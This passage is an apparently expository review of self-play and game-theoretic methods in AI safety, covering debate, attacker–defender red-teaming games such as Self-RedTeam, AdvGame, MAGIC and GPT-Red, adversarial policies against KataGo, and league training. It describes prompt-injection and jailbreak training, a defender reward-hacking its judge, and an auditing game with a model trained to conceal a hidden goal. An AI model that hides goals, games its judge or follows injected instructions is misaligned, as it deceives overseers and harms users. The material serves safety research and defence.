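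Neither player clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, fluctuated without a steady trend. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, with similarly noisy results. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each one a probability near 50%.

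Guan and Hou conclude that the players fell into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or conveying nothing useful. They attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way such models learn. Their evidence is fairly weak. Their measure of how far the proposer moved from its starting point stayed almost flat, which suggests that it barely learned anything, not that it learned a bad strategy. An experiment also can't test whether the game rewards honest splitting if the model can't split a claim into relevant parts. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was meant to address.

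Their training also differed from the game in the theorem. The estimator learned from correct labels for the subclaims, which the larger models supplied, instead of from payoffs opposed to the proposer's. This should have made its task easier, so its failure to improve is still a bad sign for models of this size.

The paper's account of earlier work also contains mistakes. It describes the 2018 theorem as covering polynomial-time debaters, but that theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which is why the later protocols were needed. It calls the estimator trusted, but the guarantee for an honest proposer holds even if the estimator lies. It also lists the wrong co-authors for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

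DeepMind's larger experiment, in which debate did improve the proposer, used a single critique and no recursive splitting, so it doesn't test these theorems either. Guan and Hou suggest a more careful sequence for future work. Researchers would first make sure the labels are reliable and the proposer's subclaims make sense, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. They would test the players on deep arguments with deliberately hidden flaws only after joint training had become stable.

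## How did attacker–defender games enter safety work?

In attacker–defender training, an attacker looks for inputs that make a defender misbehave, a judge decides whether it did, and the defender learns from its failures. This is an easier judgment than in debate, where the judge has to decide whether an answer is right. The basic game has only two moves, a prompt and a reply, so it avoids the recursive splitting that Guan and Hou could not get small models to learn. Most of the methods came from image recognition and computer security, while self-play and some of the training algorithms came from game-playing AI.

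### From images to prompts

In generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the image-maker and its opponent play a zero-sum game. The generator G turns random noise z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image x is real. With E standing for an average, the two networks train towards

min over G of (max over D of (E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))])).

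At equilibrium, the generator's images follow the same distribution as real ones, so the discriminator can do no better than assign each image a probability of 1/2 of being real. This work used game theory, but it came before AlphaGo and had little to do with programs that play board games.

Research on image classifiers supplied the defender. By 2014 it was known that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture, and researchers began adding such pictures to the training data. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed the aim as

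min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, L for its error on a picture x with the label y, and S for the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The classifier thus trains on the worst change allowed instead of a typical one. In computer security, a description of what an attacker can know and do is called a threat model, and S plays that part here. For pictures it is easy to write down, because a tiny change leaves a cat a cat. Nobody has an equally simple rule for text, where one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

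Christiano brought the idea into alignment in a 2018 post on worst-case performance. He was concerned about systems that behave well on average but fail catastrophically in rare cases. An adversary would search for inputs that provoke unacceptable behaviour, which training would then remove. He discussed this, formal verification and tools for seeing inside networks as possible ways to make distillation safer. The proposal resembles the work on classifiers more than it resembles AlphaGo Zero. It is limited because the adversary has to produce the situation that triggers the failure, and some situations may be impossible to fake.

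In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, including Irving, used one language model to write test questions for another. A classifier checked the replies of a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and flagged tens of thousands as offensive. In some of the tests, the researchers trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, using an algorithm that DeepMind had developed on Atari games. The work borrowed only a little from game AI. The chatbot didn't learn during the tests, so there was no self-play, and the name for such work, red teaming, comes from military exercises by way of computer security.

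### One model in both roles

Self-play entered safety work when researchers let both the attacker and the defender learn. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, in which a single language model plays both roles. It trains with a variant of PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI's Dota program.

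1. The attacker receives a plain request, which is as likely to be harmless as harmful.
2. It reasons in private and rewrites the request, so that a harmful one looks innocent or a harmless one looks suspicious. The meaning should stay the same.
3. The defender sees only the new version, reasons in private and replies.
4. A classifier decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.

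The game includes harmless requests so that the defender can't win by refusing everything. The defender gains h points for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses f for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's total.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rules for a later system, with h = 1 and f = 0.5. The defender's scores are then as follows.

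| Request | Reply | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 1.5 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −0.5 |

With these numbers, every harmless reply scores above zero and every harmful one below it.

### A guarantee at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove a safety theorem for a simplified version of the game. The reward model, which replaces the classifier, gives −1 to an unsafe reply, 0 to a refusal and up to 1 to a safe and useful reply. Let V(A, D) be the defender's average score when attacker A plays defender D, and let A\* and D\* be the players at a Nash equilibrium.

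1. A defender D₀ that refuses everything scores 0 against any attacker, so V(A\*, D₀) = 0.
2. At equilibrium the defender can't gain by switching to D₀, so V(A\*, D\*) is at least 0.
3. The attacker can't gain by switching either. Since its gains are the defender's losses, always sending some particular prompt y can't push the defender's score below V(A\*, D\*).
4. D\* therefore averages at least 0 on y, whatever y is.

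An average of zero is a weak form of safety. If the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt with probability p and a perfect reply otherwise, it averages −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. This is at least zero whenever p is at most one half, so the theorem allows a harmful reply to that prompt half the time. A reply also counts as unsafe only if the reward model classifies it that way. If a prompt draws out a harmful reply that the reward model misses, neither player has an incentive to change. And the theorem applies only at equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues agree is hard to reach exactly.

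Unlike the simplified game, the actual training game gives both players a bonus for setting out their reasoning in the right format, and gives the attacker another for preserving the meaning of the request. As with the word limits in DeepMind's debate experiment, the opponent doesn't lose what the player gains, so the full game isn't zero-sum. Liu and colleagues respond that these bonuses can be treated as rules about which policies are allowed. The game among allowed policies is still zero-sum, and they say the theorem then applies unchanged.

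This argument seems to have a gap. The defender must not refuse harmless requests, which rules out D₀, the policy used in the first step of the proof. A defender that refused only harmful requests could replace it. Such a policy exists in theory, but it would have to recognize every harmful request, however disguised, which is what the training is meant to teach.

### Are the players' interests opposed?

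Paulus and colleagues argue that safety games aren't naturally zero-sum. In their system, AdvGame, the defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good deflection. They expect this to be too easy for the attacker and to leave the defender unprepared for real attacks.

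AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender gives the wrong kind of reply, either complying with a harmful request or deflecting a harmless one. The table uses made-up scores to show the difference for a harmful request.

| Reply | Defender | Attacker if zero-sum | Attacker in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

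In the zero-sum column, gibberish is worth as much to the attacker as a harmful answer, but in AdvGame it is worth no more than a deflection.

This objection is good against a zero-sum game with AdvGame's own judge but weaker against Self-RedTeam. A classifier would probably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. Under the scoring rules above, the defender would then get 0.5 for answering a harmful request with gibberish and the full 1.5 for answering a harmless one that way. The attacker would score much higher if the defender's reply were actually harmful. So whether opposed payoffs encourage gibberish depends on what the judge measures.

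There is also a case for keeping the payoffs opposed. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a paper on another self-play system, credits zero-sum payoffs with stabilising training and preventing degenerate solutions in which both players' rewards rise together. Irving and colleagues made debate zero-sum for a similar reason.

OpenAI uses both kinds of payoff. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained mainly for prompt injection, which means planting instructions that a model should not follow, for example in an email or web page that it reads while working for someone else. The attacker earns a reward for achieving a specific goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. An attack that only derails the task costs the defender its reward but earns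 the attacker nothing, so the attacker can't win with gibberish. In simpler games, such as one where the defender must never reveal a PIN, a program can check who won, and the rewards are often symmetric. Opposed payoffs seem to work best when the game can also be scored exactly.

### One network or two?

AlphaGo Zero used one network for both colours, which suits Go, where both players have the same task, better than attacker–defender games, where the tasks differ. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender, so they give each role its own weights. Wen and colleagues also use separate weights, because they expect opposite goals to pull shared weights in conflicting directions. Liu and colleagues use one model for both roles but normalise the rewards for each role separately, which they found critical to learning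 both.

Some models also refused to play the attacker, a practical problem that Go programs never had. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had been safety-trained enough that it declined to write attacks. Paulus and colleagues used a version with its refusals removed as the attacker. Wen and colleagues first trained their attacker on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request.

### A stronger kind of equilibrium

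The third step of the theorem fails if the payoffs aren't opposed. Suppose some odd prompt makes the defender produce gibberish, and the attacker gains nothing from gibberish. The attacker never sends the prompt, so the defender loses nothing by handling it badly. The two can therefore be in a Nash equilibrium even though the defender still has the fault.

Wen and colleagues use a stricter condition, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender's policy to be the best possible for every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Their proof handles each prompt separately.

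1. A refusal scores at least 0, so the best available reply has some score M that is also at least 0.
2. Always giving that reply would average M, so the defender's policy must average M too.
3. No reply scores more than M. If the defender ever gave one that scored less, its average would fall below M.
4. Every reply that the defender might give therefore scores M, and the reward model counts it as safe.

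This result covers individual replies rather than averages, and it holds whatever the attacker wants because the proof doesn't use the attacker's payoff. But it requires the defender to reply as well as possible to every prompt, and if refusing is always safe, assuming this is close to assuming that the defender is safe. Training can enforce the condition only on the prompts that come up, and the rest depends on how well the model generalises. Wen and colleagues call an exact solution generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by alternating 15 training steps for the defender with 15 for the attacker. The experiments don't test the case in which the stronger condition matters most, because the two players' payoffs are still opposed apart from the attacker's formatting bonus.

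AdvGame's equilibrium also requires the defender to do its best on each prompt, but with a penalty for departing from the original model. The ideal defender then gives reply y to prompt x with probability

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the original model, R is the reward and β sets the size of the penalty. In the experiments β was 0.1. If a harmful reply scores one point less than a safe one, its odds relative to the safe one fall by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That is a large reduction, but no reply that the original model might give ever becomes impossible.

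### What the experiments found

Both later systems were compared with Self-RedTeam on the same open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The first four rows of the table show the percentage of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful reply. The last row shows the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. The first three columns of figures come from Paulus and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the judge, and the others come from Wen and colleagues, who used the classifier Qwen3Guard. Small differences between the two sets of figures mean little because the judges differed.

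| Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 36.3 | 23.7 | 5.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 32.7 | 32.3 | 4.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 36.5 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 |

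AdvGame and MAGIC were both much safer than Self-RedTeam but needlessly refused a few more requests. Liu and colleagues reported that Self-RedTeam cut successful attacks on the DAN test from 39.0% to 22.2%, but the AdvGame and MAGIC teams tested the released model and found almost no change.

The share of harmless but suspicious requests that AdvGame's defender answered fell further with Llama 3.1, from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weaker attacker, which could not write enough convincing examples of such requests for the defender to learn from.

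No experiment changed the payoffs alone, so the table doesn't show that opposed payoffs caused the worse results. The closest comparison is a version of AdvGame that scores each reply separately, as Self-RedTeam does, but keeps AdvGame's separate weights and payoffs. Attacks on this version succeeded 14.9% of the time on HarmBench, slightly below Self-RedTeam's 16.8%, though the gap was wider on WildJailbreak (22.3% against 41.1%).

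Other parts of the training method mattered more. The full system has its judge compare two replies and generates training data with a running average of recent models. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score replies one at a time, the HarmBench figure rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. Without the running average, it rose to 19.9%. The harm from scoring replies one at a time was easy to miss during training, because rewards were higher even as results on independent tests got worse. They interpret this as reward hacking, in this case by exploiting the judge.

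All three groups also tested whether the attacker needs to learn, which debate experiments had not settled for critics. Their results are easiest to compare on WildJailbreak, although the models and judges differ from row to row.

| System | Successful attacks, fixed attacker or attack data | Successful attacks, learning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam (Qwen2.5-14B) | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| AdvGame (Qwen2.5-7B) | 16.6% | 8.5% |
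| MAGIC (Qwen2.5-7B) | 12.7% | 19.8% |

MAGIC is the exception, but its defender was also more useful when the attacker learned. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, it answered 94.5%, compared with 81.2% when the attacker was fixed. In controlled runs at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues also found that defenders facing an attacker that learned through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

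The defender's learning also helps the attacker. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes automated attackers that often repeat known strategies or find new ones that don't work. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks relied on a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, presumably because the defender kept learning to stop whatever had worked before. OpenAI went further and trained GPT-Red against a population of defenders.

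### Games for testing finished models

A trained attacker can also test models that took no part in its training. In scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. Part of the advantage came from being able to try attacks on the target and revise them, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as humans when it couldn't do this and much better when it could. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's later attempts against that model succeeded in the same kind of scenario.

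Such attacks reveal bad behaviour that a judge can recognise in a single exchange, but a model with a hidden goal might behave well in every exchange anyone thinks to try. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used an auditing game to test whether investigators could find such a goal. One team trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even where their ratings were mistaken, and to conceal this. Four other teams knew only that something was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data worked out the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

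Auditing games share little with game-playing AI except the format. The players in this one were people, who played once over a few days and didn't train by self-play, search a tree of moves or try to reach an equilibrium. The exercise was closer to a security drill, in which one team plants a weakness and another looks for it.

Auditing games, like Go, can be scored exactly. The team that plants the goal in a model can tell for certain whether the investigators have found it, which is rarely possible when someone audits a real model. But a goal that researchers train in on purpose may leave clearer traces than one that develops by accident, so success in the game is only indirect evidence that the same methods would find a goal nobody had planted.

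## Does self-play leave weaknesses, and can a league find them?

A defender that resists every attacker it faced in training can still fail against a new one. The safety theorems for attacker–defender games rule this out only if training has reached an equilibrium, which nobody can check directly for a language model. Go is easier to test, because the rules decide who won and researchers can train a new opponent against a finished program.

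### Forgetting old opponents

A game is non-transitive if strategy A usually beats B and B usually beats C, but C usually beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is a pure example, and StarCraft has milder ones. An early attack tends to beat a player who spends everything on the economy, and a strong early defence beats the attack. But the player who spent on the economy overtakes the one who spent on defence.

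A program trained by self-play can lose skills in such a game. Once the current copy it plays against has stopped attacking early, an early defence uses resources without any benefit, so training gradually removes it. The old attack would then work again, but no opponent uses it, so the weakness doesn't show up in the win rate.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) measured this forgetting in AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. The program's worst win rate against any of its earlier versions, averaged over training, was 46% with plain self-play and about 70% with methods that included past opponents. The problem barely showed in Elo ratings, where plain self-play reached 1,519 and a mixture of self-play and past opponents reached 1,540. Fictitious self-play, which chooses all earlier versions equally often,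 led to less forgetting but reached only 1,143 because it wastes many games on opponents the program always beats.

### AlphaStar's league

League training keeps old opponents but chooses among them more carefully. DeepMind trained 12 agents at once, in three roles, and regularly saved frozen copies of them as further opponents, almost 900 in all.

| Role | Opponents | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
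| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, or earlier versions of them while it is still losing badly | Each time it adds a copy to the league |
| League exploiter (6) | All past players | A quarter of the times it adds a copy |

When an agent plays past players, it meets each one with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ,

where x is the agent's chance of winning and p sets how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. Suppose p is 2 and a main agent beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays them in 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. If it trained to maximise its average win rate over all opponents, it could ignore one rare strategy that always beat it. Under this rule, it keeps meeting that strategy until it can cope.

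An exploiter only needs to find a weakness, so it can be a poor player in general. DeepMind (2019) compared exploiters to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. In one match, AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a wall of buildings. In an interview with Rock Paper Shotgun, Oriol Vinyals credited this habit to reinforcement learning in general, but "especially" to the exploiters. In simplified tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

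The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Every agent began by imitating human games, and training penalised it for straying too far from them, so the agents had not learned from self-play alone. In the simplified tests, an agent trained without human data was rated only 149, below the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. Vinyals and colleagues point out that AlphaStar played anonymously, so the matches didn't directly measure how well someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

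### Two rounds of response oracles

A league relies on rules of thumb to choose opponents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had described a more general method, policy-space response oracles. It starts with a small set of policies and repeats three steps:

1. Play the policies in the set against each other and record the payoffs in a table.
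2. Choose a mix of the policies, for example an equilibrium of the game in the table.
3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against that mix, and add it to the set.

An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response. Starting with only rock, the method solves rock-paper-scissors in two rounds.

| | Policies in the set | Equilibrium mix | Best response | Its average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
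| Round 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Round 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Result | Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | Any move | 0 |

In round 2 the equilibrium gives rock no weight, because paper beats it. Plain self-play would next train only against scissors and return to rock. Here the set still contains rock and paper when scissors is added, so the next equilibrium uses all three.

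The choice of mix affects how quickly this happens. If round 2 used rock and paper equally often, as fictitious play would, paper would score 1/2 on average against the mix, and scissors would score 0. The method would then add paper again instead of scissors.

With exact best responses, the equilibrium version always converges in a finite two-player zero-sum game. But Lanctot and colleagues note that it may have to add every possible strategy first, as it does here. This is easy with three moves but infeasible in Go. Reinforcement learning also finds only approximate best responses, so it may miss a strategy that beats the current mix and make a weak set of strategies look unbeatable.

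### Beating a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that self-play can leave serious weaknesses. The researchers attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with an adversary trained much like AlphaZero. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during search. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

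Their first adversary got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the formal Tromp-Taylor rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. They then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, which found a more serious fault. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

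The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million simulations, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. More search helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness. The attack used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training.

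The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, and KataGo normally beats everyone else, so the three form a cycle. This was surprising because Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that real games resemble a spinning top, with many cycles among middling players but few among the best. People can learn the adversary's strategy too. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a KataGo program online. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

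### Three defences

People can easily explain and avoid the attack, so it seemed a program should be able to learn to avoid it too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | KataGo-style defender's simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-picked ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
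| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer had introduced the hand-picked positions in December 2022, at first in 0.08% of training games. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But a new adversary won with a larger ring, and another used an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This last adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 simulations, and was trained with 6% of the compute used to train KataGo.

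In the nine-round experiment, the defender learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time when it searched enough. The ninth adversary, which used 26% as much computing as the defender, found another version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had not taken part in the earlier rounds. With less than 5% of the defender's computing, it won 81% of games when the defender ran 512 simulations, but 4% when the defender ran 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks harder but not impossible.

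The third defence tested whether the fault came from the type of network that Go programs use, which may evaluate groups of stones by local patterns. The network type is probably not the cause, since a different type had the same fault. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that evaluates positions the same way is unlikely to build the ones that both misjudge.

There seem to be no published attacks on KataGo, or defences of it, from 2025 or 2026. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play programs in small poker games and other settings by letting an adversary remove some of their available moves. Within one family of poker games, the adversary's removals did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones, rising to 4.8 times as the game became larger, and further training did not help the programs recover. This is a different kind of fragility, because the adversary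 changes the rules and an equilibrium strategy for the original game has no guarantees under the new ones.

### A guarantee for players nobody has trained

An equilibrium player is guaranteed to score at least half on average. KataGo scored less than 3% against the ring attack at 4,096 simulations, so it was nowhere near equilibrium, despite its rating. Its losses don't contradict the theorem, but they show that self-play training failed here to produce the equilibrium player that the guarantee requires.

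The absence of cycling also doesn't show that training has come close enough. In the nine-round experiment, both attackers and defenders could usually beat opponents from earlier rounds, yet a new adversary still found a weakness. The cross-play check in DeepMind's debate training has the same limitation. A better test is to freeze the player and use substantial compute to train an opponent only to beat it.

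According to the summary of a talk by Jaques (2025), *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Nash equilibrium gives a defender theoretical guarantees of handling any adversarial prompt safely. Those guarantees apply to a defender at equilibrium, which self-play training may not reach. Go had exact scoring, opposed payoffs and a narrow choice of moves, and self-play still left a weakness that an amateur could understand. A trained language model probably has more such weaknesses, although training can still make them hard to find.

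### What reached alignment

Alignment researchers have borrowed several parts of the league. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) came closest to response oracles. It treats a multi-turn conversation as a game between an attacking "red team" and a defending "blue team", builds populations of both, and chooses mixes by solving the game between the policies found so far. It also rewards attackers for being different from each other. In earlier work against a fixed defender, 54.7% of one attacker's prompts were about stealing and 23.1% were about killing. The paper proves that its method converges to an approximate equilibrium, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a practical attacker will find every weakness.

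Later systems mostly keep old opponents without a full league. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) trains an agent to resist prompt injection from all previous versions of its attacker, explicitly to prevent cycles. The trained agents fell for fewer attacks and completed more of their tasks. *CoER* (2026) uses current and past versions of both sides, and its attacker starts by imitating 3,995 successful attack conversations, much as AlphaStar started from human games. *CoDeL* (2026) uses a population along with Monte Carlo tree search, which produces new attacks by combining and altering existing ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* replays a model's past failures instead of its past opponents, which is closer to KataGo's use of hand-picked positions. Self-RedTeam has no population because one current model plays both sides.

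*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, provides the clearest measurement of what a population adds. It describes training four attackers to hide known security flaws in program changes and four defenders to spot them. Every 50 rounds, the researchers replaced the weakest policy with an altered copy of a strong one or a blend of two. They report that a single attacker and defender tend to collapse onto one strategy. The table gives the defender's average accuracy on flawed and sound changes to unfamiliar programs, where guessing scores 50%.

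| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single pair | 61.4% |
| Four defenders without joint training | 62.2% |
| Populations, ordinary reward comparison | 62.5% |
| Populations, comparison on identical tasks | 64.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the last step, which compares each policy's reward with that of another policy given the same task and opponents. The population added only about one point. The population helped more in a second test on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It cut the rate of successful attacks from 8.2% to 5.9%, and the comparison cut it to 4.6%. Pahwa and colleagues distinguish their method from a league, which uses its population mainly to supply opponents.

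OpenAI's GPT-Red is the closest thing to a league that a leading AI company has documented. Wallace and colleagues found in early experiments that an attacker facing one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, the attacker had to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. GPT-Red itself trained against a range of earlier models up to GPT-5.5.

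The roles differ from AlphaStar's because this training produces an attacker, which OpenAI keeps separate from the models it releases. The published account describes no separate exploiters and no rule that matches players more often with opponents they lose to. No laboratory seems to have documented safety training with all the parts of AlphaStar's league. Outside safety training, a reduced form of the method is still in use. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing program draws 75% of its opponents from past versions of itself and the rest from 20 fixed policies.

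### Oracles for debate

This has been tried less in debate. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested practising against earlier opponents, but the main training experiments since then have used current copies of one model. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem theoretically. If a statement is n bits long, there are N = 2ⁿ possible statements, too many to list in a payoff table, so the paper assumes an oracle that can find the best reply to everything the opponent has said so far.

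The measure of progress is regret, which is how much more a player could have earned over T rounds by making the single best choice in every round. If two players' average regret shrinks towards zero in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium. An exact oracle isn't enough to guarantee this, because in the worst case regret grows with √N, where N is the number of options. If the oracle adds random noise to the value of each option before choosing, regret grows only with √(T ln N).

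There are N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible statements of 1,000 bits, so √N is about 10¹⁵⁰, while ln N is about 693. Ignoring constants, about 69,000 rounds would reduce average regret to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise keeps a player from becoming so predictable that an opponent can always counter its next move. In small debate experiments, Chen and colleagues found that adding noise improved the outcome in some scenarios.

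The theorem assumes an oracle that finds the best reply among all possible statements, so the hard part is building that oracle. A language model can suggest a good reply, but not necessarily the best one. KataGo did not discover the ring attack in training, although the attack was simple enough for a person to learn. If an oracle missed a winning argument in the same way, two debaters could appear to reach equilibrium when neither had found that argument.

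### Cost, judges and cycles

The amount of computing required is probably one reason nobody has built a full league for safety. AlphaStar's 12 agents each used 32 specialised processors for 44 days, or nearly 17,000 processor-days in total. GPT-Red alone took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, so adding several exploiters of the same size would require a lot more. Smaller leagues need much less. Pahwa and colleagues trained small add-ons to one shared model, each about 0.1% of its size, on a single machine with four graphics processors. In the nine-round Go experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which suggests that most of a league's computing should go to exploiters.

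A league also needs a judge that exploiters can't fool. StarCraft exploiters have to win the game, but an attacker facing a learned judge might write something harmless that the judge wrongly marks as a successful attack. The matching rule would then make this error worse. Suppose the defender "loses" 95% of games to this false attacker and 30% to a real one. With p equal to 2, the weights are 0.90 and 0.09, so the defender would play about 91% of these games against the false attacker and mostly learn to satisfy a mistaken judge.

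Pahwa and colleagues avoid this in programming by running each attack. When they judged the code without running it, the method flagged 18.3% of the changes that no attack could exploit. Their jailbreak tests still rely on a classifier during training, and they acknowledge that the system inherits its blind spots. For questions about what people value, there is no program to run, so adding exploiters before improving the judge could do more harm than good.

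It is also unclear how often language games cycle. Ma and colleagues report that their red-teaming game has the spinning-top shape, which would make a population useful. At OpenAI, however, later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, with little sign of forgetting. If that pattern is typical, keeping hundreds of old opponents may not be worthwhile. There would still be a case for exploiters, because KataGo was weak against a strategy that its earlier opponents had never used.

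## Can human preferences be treated as a game?

Strategies in StarCraft can beat one another in a cycle, and so can answers to a question when people vote on them. The usual way of training language models on human preferences cannot represent such a cycle because it gives each answer a single score. Nash learning from human feedback drops the scores and treats the preferences as the payoffs of a game.

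### Three answers that no score can fit

Researchers call the usual method, in which people pick the better of two answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from their choices to give each answer y a score r(y), so that the chance of y beating another answer y′ is

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

The Bradley–Terry model scores answers much as Elo ratings score chess players. Training then pushes the policy to write answers with high scores and penalizes it for moving too far from the original model.

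Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a relative, and the model could be frank (A), be sympathetic (B) or list the options (C). Of the people judging the answers, 40% rank them A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Prediction of the best-fitting scores |
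|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65% | 48% |
| B against C | 75% | 58% |
| C against A | 60% | 43% |

No scores can match these majorities, because they would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. A policy that maximised the score would always give answer B, although 65% of people prefer A to B.

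B ranks first because it has the highest average win rate against the other two answers, 55% compared with 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this result is general. With unlimited comparisons and no limits on the scores, a reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda rule, an 18th-century voting method. The rule favours broadly acceptable answers, and its critics say it favours bland ones.

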